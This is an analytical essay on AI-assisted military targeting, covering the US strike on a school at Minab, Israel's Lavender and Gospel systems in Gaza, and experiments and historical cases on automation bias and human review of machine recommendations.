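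The Pentagon also had teams of specialists whose job was to prevent civilian deaths by mapping where civilians live and work, estimating whether people are present and developing less dangerous ways to strike. President Biden's administration expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth then cut several of them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one, according to people with direct knowledge cited by the Los Angeles Times.

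Nobody from the Centcom team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. A review might also have failed if the reviewer had relied on the same record. But mapping the civilian surroundings involves asking who uses each building, and a reviewer asking that would find a walled yard with play markings hard to miss.

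Centcom officers created target coordinates from the DIA's data, and the Navy fired the missiles. The weapons seem to have worked properly. According to Gulf News, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and rejected the idea that a missile had strayed from the neighbouring base.

### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86.4 seconds. This average is not the time teams spent checking each target, because they work in parallel and start before the war.

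The average review time depends on the number of teams, the hours they worked and the number of targets. If 40 teams had each worked 12 hours a day for four days before the war, they would have had 1,920 team-hours for 1,000 targets, or nearly two hours per target. Five teams on the same schedule would have had about 14 minutes per target. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual average.

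Even an accurate average of the time spent per target could mislead, because staff may spend half a day on a bunker beside a hospital and two minutes on a naval base that has been in the files for decades. On paper, the Minab site was a familiar enemy installation, so it may have received less attention than most targets.

The pace slowed after the opening. Centcom reported 5,500 targets by 11 March, the war's twelfth day, or about 460 a day. From then until day 38, when the White House count passed 13,000, the average was about 290 a day. The pace was therefore highest at the start, on a date that Washington had chosen. The Minab site was also what officers call a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance. Unlike a mobile launcher, which may be gone in minutes, the building had stood in the same place for years.

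Planners had a military reason to move quickly, since any Iranian missile battery that survived the first day could fire back. But they did not need to recheck every target with equal care. They could have sorted the targets by the date of last verification, then re-examined those verified longest ago or postponed striking them until the second or third day. Bypassing the prompts about old intelligence removed an easy way to decide which targets the limited number of reviewers should check.

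### Whether people, old data or Maven were to blame

Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or had failed to add public information about the school to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program could have compared the images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. According to Klare, officials had told The New York Times a week earlier that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

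These accounts date from March, before the inquiry's findings emerged, and later reporting corrects one part of them. An analyst did notice the changes, but the correction remained in the wrong system. This still supports the view that people and poor record-keeping were at fault.

Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the inquiry, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Someone who did could take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the record was sound, when the software may never have checked it.

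Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true, because staff can trust a program too much even when it works as the contract describes.

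The bad record is the best-supported cause. Several news organisations reported it separately, and military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site as a target if they had known it was a school. The evidence of overreliance on Maven is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. Military investigators may be tempted to share the blame with a contractor, and Palantir has an obvious interest in denying that overreliance on Maven was a cause.

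If CNN is right that a program warned that the intelligence was old and commanders overrode the warning, they trusted the software too little. Both accounts could still be right. Senior commanders may have waived the prompts for a whole group of targets, so that staff later in the process saw no warning and assumed the intelligence had been checked. No source has confirmed this sequence.

The Pentagon probably has the evidence to settle much of the dispute. The target platform's logs should show whether a prompt appeared for the Minab record and who, if anyone, dismissed it. If someone dismissed a prompt, most of the responsibility would fall on commanders. If no prompt appeared, the question would be whether anyone had asked the platform's developers to build one that covered such records.

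Older war plans would help show how much Maven's recommendation mattered. The United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list. The software probably changed little if planners had also marked the facility for a first-day strike before they used Maven, but it contributed more if the facility was struck that day only because Maven ranked it highly, even though people made the classification.

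Investigators could also look at the other thousand or so targets. Suppose that, among sites with old records, reviewers removed 10% of those Maven ranked low but only 1% of those it ranked high. Unless the highly ranked sites were easier to verify, this would suggest that reviewers were deferring to the ranking. Interviews and training materials could show where staff got the idea that Maven checked for stale data.

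The role of Claude, the language model then used in Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nothing published shows what, if anything, it did with the Minab record.

### The duty to verify, and what happens when the data are wrong

The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building is not a military objective in 2026 merely because it was a barracks in 2013. If in doubt, attackers must presume that a school is civilian.

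Article 57 of the protocol adds a duty of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions in how they attack. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, which means the duty continues after someone approves the target. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security describes these provisions as binding customary law.

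Lawyers differ on how to treat an attack based on a false record. In one view, an attack directed at a school is unlawful whatever the attackers believed. The American view allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful, since commanders can act only on the information they have. Under both views, planners had a separate duty to check the target. It is hard to call a belief reasonable if the people who held it skipped an easy way to test it.

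Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, the means and the danger. An officer with five minutes to stop a launcher from firing may have to rely on an hour-old image. The strike may still be lawful even if a family has moved into the shed beside the launcher since the image was taken. The school at Minab was a fixed building, its civilian use had been visible in commercial images for years, and US forces chose the day of the attack. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the standard of doing everything feasible.

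The law takes practical limits into account, so a commander could answer that checking 1,000 records takes people and time, and that delay would have lost the attackers the element of surprise. But the US government had set the deadline itself and cut the team that examined civilian risks, which weakens its argument that checking was impossible.

A violation of these rules is not automatically a war crime. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called for the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime. Just Security thought a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, was unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and on the facts then known, nobody in the chain had realised the building was a school.

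In September the UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It found that US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence but falls short of knowing that the building was a school. CNN's report about bypassed prompts partly supports this finding. A commander who ignores a warning that intelligence is years out of date accepts a risk of hitting the wrong target, but how large that risk seemed for this building depends on the content of the warning.

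Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Reuters reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while officials cited by Bloomberg say the target came from an old classification. This difference needs explaining. Both accounts may be true, but if planners had a recent report about who was in the building, they also had good reason to check a recent image of it. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

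Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge against individual Americans. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The charge could still be difficult to prove because it is not publicly known who was responsible for updating the Minab record.

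### The unreleased report and the new checks

A general from outside Centcom led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted an initial report to Centcom in April, CNN reported in July. Centcom let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews, although the interviews could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Centcom also had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said skipping this stage was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace it, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years.

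By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the causes of the strike had still not been officially stated, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). It is unclear whether the military has disciplined anyone.

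The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The 30 days do not begin, however, as long as the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, as it does now.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work described the functions this way and said they had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many bad targets the checks miss or how many good ones they flag by mistake. The change does not prove that Maven was at fault, since a company may well add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause.

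The new checks make more verification feasible, so commanders will find it harder to justify skipping it. But staff still have to act on the warnings. If the software flags 200 targets out of 1,000 on the eve of a war and each takes an hour to resolve, staff must do 200 hours of skilled work or postpone those strikes. Commanders under the same pressure as in February could bypass the new flags as they reportedly bypassed the old prompts, unless the rules require a named officer to give a reason for each bypass. The software also needs access to the right data. It could not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had first connected it to the system that held the note.

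## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

The Israeli military used two software systems in Gaza to help identify targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other fixed sites to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Membership in an armed group does not show up in a satellite image, so it is harder to check than a building record like the outdated one that kept the school at Minab on a target list.

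Most of the claims about Lavender come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, draws on the accounts of six officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that Lavender and Gospel exist but reject this account of how officers used them.

### Gospel and the supply of targets

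In a 2021 book, the officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures are for targets produced, not strikes. Comparing a day of wartime work with an annual total also exaggerates the gain.

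According to RUSI, a London defence research institute, a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts combines drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Gospel helps process this material. For example, if a known commander's calls keep coming from one house and drones film guards at its door, the software might suggest that an analyst look at the house. Dawn reports that the IDF once said Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF later said only that the software suggests objects for an analyst to research. A separate system, Fire Factory, helped plan air strikes in 2021, according to IEMed (2025).

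The war began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. About 48 hours later, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. The total does not show how many Gospel had suggested.

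### How a score becomes a target

IDF rules allow attacks on people who take a direct part in fighting or whom analysts identify as members of an organised armed group. If an analyst wrongly identifies a civilian as a member, that person will look like a lawful target to everyone who handles the file afterwards.

Lavender was trained on data about known operatives and then used to find similar people, according to Fortune (2024). Its output depends heavily on who counts as an operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training examples included civil-defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. If so, the software could give a rescue worker a high score without malfunctioning, because it was trained on the wrong examples.

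The software then compares each resident with the examples, using features drawn from surveillance data. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if the person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed addresses and phone numbers, or appeared in Hamas files. These can be weak clues. A neighbourhood chat group might include one militant and 200 people who joined for news about the water supply. Bombing also forced people to move and to borrow phones, so a model that had learned in peacetime to associate frequent moves with militancy would have become less reliable just when the army began to depend on it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Lavender, Gospel and two other Israeli tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, although it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

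Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. Someone had to choose the score above which the software would mark a person as a suspected operative. The sources said that this threshold changed over time and that superiors pressed them for more targets.

In the first weeks of the war, according to the investigation, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was male. This check would miss a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake, for example because he had bought a militant's old phone.

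Finally, the military had to find the person. The sources described a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that tracked men marked as targets and signalled when they had entered their family homes, where the army often bombed them at night. Even if the military has identified the right man, it can still strike the wrong people at this stage. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts a soldier's testimony about a father who had gone out and left his phone in the apartment. The soldier said the bomb killed the man's two young daughters.

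### What 10% of 37,000 means

Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10%. The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names about two weeks into the war. The army then approved broad use of the system.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this figure assumes that the sample represented the whole list and that the checkers were right. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 7% to 13% for the true error rate, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers presumably relied on the same intelligence files and definition of an operative, so if they counted a civil-defence worker as Hamas, they would have recorded an error as a correct identification.

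The figure of 3,700 is the number of people wrongly marked, not the number killed. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and officers may have removed some names. But the figure excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on marked men, whether or not those men were correctly marked.

The last assumption is that the threshold stayed at the level used in the check. The following table shows why this matters. Its numbers, including the total of 40,000 operatives in Gaza, are invented, except for the 37,000 people marked and the 10% error rate in the middle row.

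| Threshold | People marked | Operatives found | Operatives missed | Civilians wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,000 | 19,500 | 20,500 | 500 (2.5%) |
| 80 | 37,000 | 33,300 | 6,700 | 3,700 (10%) |
| 70 | 60,000 | 38,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 (37%) |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds another 4,700 operatives to the list, but also another 18,300 civilians. About 80% of the people added are civilians, although the error rate for the whole list is 37%, because the people with the highest scores are already on it and civilians vastly outnumber operatives among everyone else. If officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they were short of targets, the 10% error rate from the earlier sample would not apply to the people they added.

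As in the launcher and lorry example in the first section, a low error rate can still produce many wrong entries. In the middle row, the software wrongly marks only about one civilian in 600, but civilians make up one in ten entries on the list.

More thorough checking was probably feasible. Making 37,000 checks takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The longer checks would take 77 people about a month, working eight-hour shifts with no days off. A directorate with hundreds of staff could perhaps have managed that, though it would have had fewer targets ready in the first weeks, and some cases would have needed far longer than half an hour.

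### The Israeli military's account

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of operatives it could attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). The IDF also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024).

The IDF (2024) gives the fullest official description of the two systems, last updated in October 2026. The procedures it describes require an analyst to independently examine any suggestion from Gospel and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. They do not allow a person to be identified as a target solely because they appear in Lavender. The IDF says the tools make intelligence work more precise and reduce errors.

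In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source says that after a target is identified, other staff plan the strike, lawyers review the plan and the intelligence, and an operational commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back. The commander can still reconsider if new information arrives. The IDF requires a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

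This account describes the rules, while the officers who spoke to Abraham described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both can be accurate. A procedure may require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure may spend 20 seconds on it. Nor do the later stages necessarily make up for a hurried first one, because lawyers and commanders, as at Minab, judge the target that the file describes. (The next section covers experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors.)

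The IDF's denial that Lavender predicts anything is harder to reconcile with the reporting. The Washington Post's sources, like Abraham's, described a score for how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. A database that cross-references intelligence sources can also contain such a score, so the IDF and these sources could be describing the same tool. The IDF's long description of Lavender does not mention scores.

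Ben Daniel raises a different objection, which would apply even if every officer followed the rules. He argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions, and that the laws of war reveal little about the total because they apply to each attack separately. Assessing each strike is still worthwhile, because an honest assessment can stop one. But his argument explains why an officer's approval of each strike is poor evidence of restraint in the whole campaign. He goes too far in claiming that killing on this scale could not have happened without AI, since armies destroyed whole cities long before they had such software.

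### What later reporting has confirmed, disputed or left open

The Washington Post's account partly corroborates Abraham's but separates the two systems less clearly. Its sources described Gospel as an umbrella system that received estimates from various algorithms and that analysts could query. An analyst may therefore have received both a person's score and a suggested building through the same program.

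*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports on another later investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even when up to 20 civilians might die. Without such an order, a long list of junior suspects would have been less useful, because fewer strikes on their homes could have gone ahead.

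In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian published figures from an Israeli intelligence database listing 34,973 Hamas and 12,702 Islamic Jihad operatives. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, most of them junior. According to Common Dreams, the IDF confirmed that the database existed but called the published figures incorrect without explaining why. The size of the database makes a Lavender list of 37,000 names plausible, but it does not show that the same people were on both lists or how many of the civilians died in strikes Lavender prompted.

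In *NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, intelligence officers and soldiers describe how the military routinely built civilian deaths into its targeting decisions (Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). One interviewee, who appears to have helped develop the software, says that Lavender identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members, with a 15% margin of error, which would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrong numbers. This count does not necessarily correct the earlier figure, because a person may have several phones and the threshold may have been different. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no second source for many of its claims and that some English subtitles are more definite than what the speakers said.

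In a 10-page reply published on 1 October, the military said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that no directive had automatically authorised strikes endangering a fixed number of civilians (Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*). It said the film-makers had mistaken the thresholds for permission to kill that many people, when they determine how senior the approving officer must be. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) notes that the military did not say what the thresholds were. An officer with authority to approve a strike can still refuse it, so the military's distinction is real. But how much the approval requirement protected civilians depends on how often officers refused, which the military has not published either.

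The IDF also argued that most of the interviewees had seen only the early, intelligence stage of targeting. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes the same criticism. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some interviewees had taken part in final authorisation and that its reporters had checked testimony against leaked documents and more than 100 other sources. The criticism somewhat weakens claims about what commanders finally approved, such as one interviewee's statement that commanders accepted 500 expected civilian deaths for one target, which the IDF flatly denies. It weakens the claims about Lavender much less, because intelligence staff would know how carefully they checked its output.

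The film and the 2024 investigation share a reporter and probably some sources, so they are not two independent confirmations. The error rate in particular has no independent support. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems, though it says the evidence suggests that speed mattered more than accuracy. No official inquiry appears to have published an audit of either system. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding depends on Lavender having worked largely as the sources described.

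Investigators could audit the use of Lavender without revealing how it computes its scores. They could go through the marked people by date and compare each day's threshold, the time an analyst spent, any second source in the file and the number of names that officers rejected. The claim of a "rubber stamp" would be hard to deny if officers rejected almost nobody even when the threshold was low, but the military's account would look much stronger if they regularly rejected one name in five.

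Israel has since used automated identification for other purposes. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes a large facial-recognition programme at checkpoints in Gaza that reportedly collects Palestinians' biometric data without their knowledge or consent. A face match also depends on a threshold, and if it is set low, soldiers stop more of the wrong people. They can correct the mistake by questioning the person, which is impossible after an air strike. According to All Israel News, the military also uses tools modelled on GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, to sort and analyse Arabic-language social media. No error rate for either use appears to be public.

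## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's errors

An officer's approval of a recommended target protects civilians only if the officer notices when the recommendation is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely. People may act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite habit, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable. Experiments on either habit in military decisions are recent and few, and their results do not all agree.

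### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether each aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

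People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. That may be right, but they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates don't measure how often people made mistakes. People who had failed every practice round also had good reason to take advice, and they followed the AI more often than people who had passed them all.

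Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier test, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to work out the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, calculated over a larger set of rounds that includes those with correct advice.

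Defense One (2026) took this as a sign that West Point's teaching about AI had worked. The paper says it cannot prove that training made the difference, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this gap, but future officers may also have taken a test of aircraft recognition more seriously. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier. Once the researchers compared cadets with civilians, a person's background in AI did not predict fewer errors, which weakens the case that learning about AI helped.

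The same paper reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These rates may result from how the researchers counted. According to the paper, they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The paper counts 516, so the researchers seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the study provides very little evidence about algorithm aversion.

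### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then reverse their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

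When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% and 65.0% of rounds, respectively. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the first experiment and 41.3% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a little harsh. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right, so they could not find out that the robot's answers were random. If a person and a robot were each right 72% of the time, independently, they would disagree in about five rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in six, a difference hardly anyone could notice. When two equally good judges disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so it isn't foolish to switch half the time. However, participants' initial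 assumption that the robot was good is worrying. In the second experiment they rated it as more capable than themselves, with no evidence except its manner. An officer approving strikes on distant buildings may also get little feedback, at least until long after the next decision.

The largest military study found the opposite tendency. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The participants worked with a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, had left open whether personnel would defer more to software or to human analysts. Participants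 were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, according to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The summary does not give the size of the gap.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust software more than their colleagues. It is weaker evidence that they would correct the software's errors, because approving fewer strikes is different from rejecting the mistaken ones. If ten of 100 recommendations are mistaken and a suspicious officer rejects 30 at random, about seven of the mistaken strikes will still go ahead. The experiment also gave people a few scenarios to consider, whereas officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds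 on each name from a long list, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably inaccurate. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

Two other projects found people wary of machines that advise on moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that people may sometimes disregard a system's data. But a moral dilemma often has no agreed answer, so neither project can show how well people catch a factual error, such as a school labelled as a barracks.

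### Patriot and Aegis

Both habits have contributed to deaths. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar, help crews identify them, and can fire automatically while a person supervises. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), compares how the two services trained their crews and set their rules.

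Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, since a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. Critics said the training relied on rote drills rather than judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches in total.

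Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, advertised "man-in-the-loop (human) override". The CSET comparison notes that the system was in a semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person had confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

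Automation bias was only part of the cause. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a series of human and technical failures. It also faulted the displays, the software and the operating rules, which did not suit the mission. Rules designed for stopping ballistic missiles make less sense for aircraft, which fly more slowly and may be friendly.

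The Navy tended to rely on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes nonetheless shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

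The CSET report presents the Vincennes case as a bias against the machine, but the evidence for that is weak. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A frightened crew can misread a display without distrusting it. The Navy manual that the report quotes to show a sceptical attitude to the equipment dates from 1991, so it is poor evidence of how the crew had trained three years earlier.

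The accidents show that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard, because people decided to fire on the airliner and confirmed at least some of the mistaken Patriot attacks. Two accidents with one system and one with the other are too few to show which policy is safer.

### Why five reviewers can make the same mistake

In theory, adding reviewers greatly reduces the chance that an error goes unnoticed. If each of five reviewers misses a wrong target 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, all five will miss the same one once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵).

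Reviewers who read the same file, however, are not independent. Suppose each reviewer still misses 100 wrong targets out of 1,000, but 50 of those misses come from false information in the file that fools every reviewer. The other 50 are individual mistakes. The table compares this case with full independence and with a case in which every miss comes from the shared file.

| Number of reviewers | All misses independent | Half the misses from a shared record | All misses from a shared record |
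|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 |

*Wrong targets that every reviewer misses, out of 1,000 wrong targets*

In the middle column, a second reviewer catches most of the errors the first one misses. The third, fourth and fifth together catch only about three more. The approvals before the strike on the school at Minab were probably closer to the right-hand column, because the reviewers seem to have started from the same outdated record.

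Giving one reviewer a different source would help much more. If that person ignores the file, looks at a recent image and catches nine in ten of the shared errors, the 50 remaining mistakes fall to about five. The second source has to be separate from the first. A language model's summary of the same database repeats the database's mistake in new words, and a reviewer may take it for confirmation.

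### Training, showing uncertainty and judging first

The evidence for training is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments gave some soldiers a course and others none, then compared their errors. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people follow it more often, if it moves them from no knowledge to a little. The criticisms of Patriot training suggest that training on the particular system's mistakes would be more useful than general lessons or faster drills, though none of these studies tested that.

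West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparable civilians hardly reacted. The cadets' response was reasonable, but it did not protect them from bad advice, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong under both descriptions. A reassuring label therefore helps only if someone has measured the system's accuracy in the conditions where it is being used. For example, telling an analyst that a classifier is "extensively tested" would be dangerous if it works in clear weather but fails in snow.

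In the Israeli study, explanations made personnel less averse to the software and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. This helps when a recommendation is right, but a detailed explanation of a wrong one might either expose the error or make it more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation increased misplaced trust, particularly among people with little background in AI. The designs that worked best prompted users to verify the output.

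A third remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments and the simulated drone strikes all did this, but in the drone strikes most people still deferred to the robot when it disagreed, so the remedy is not enough by itself. These experiments cannot show how much it helps, because they had no group that saw the advice first. The best direct evidence is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, in which people planned healthy meals. Measures that forced them to think analytically reduced overtrust. Such measures can include a pause before the advice appears or a button that users must press to get it.

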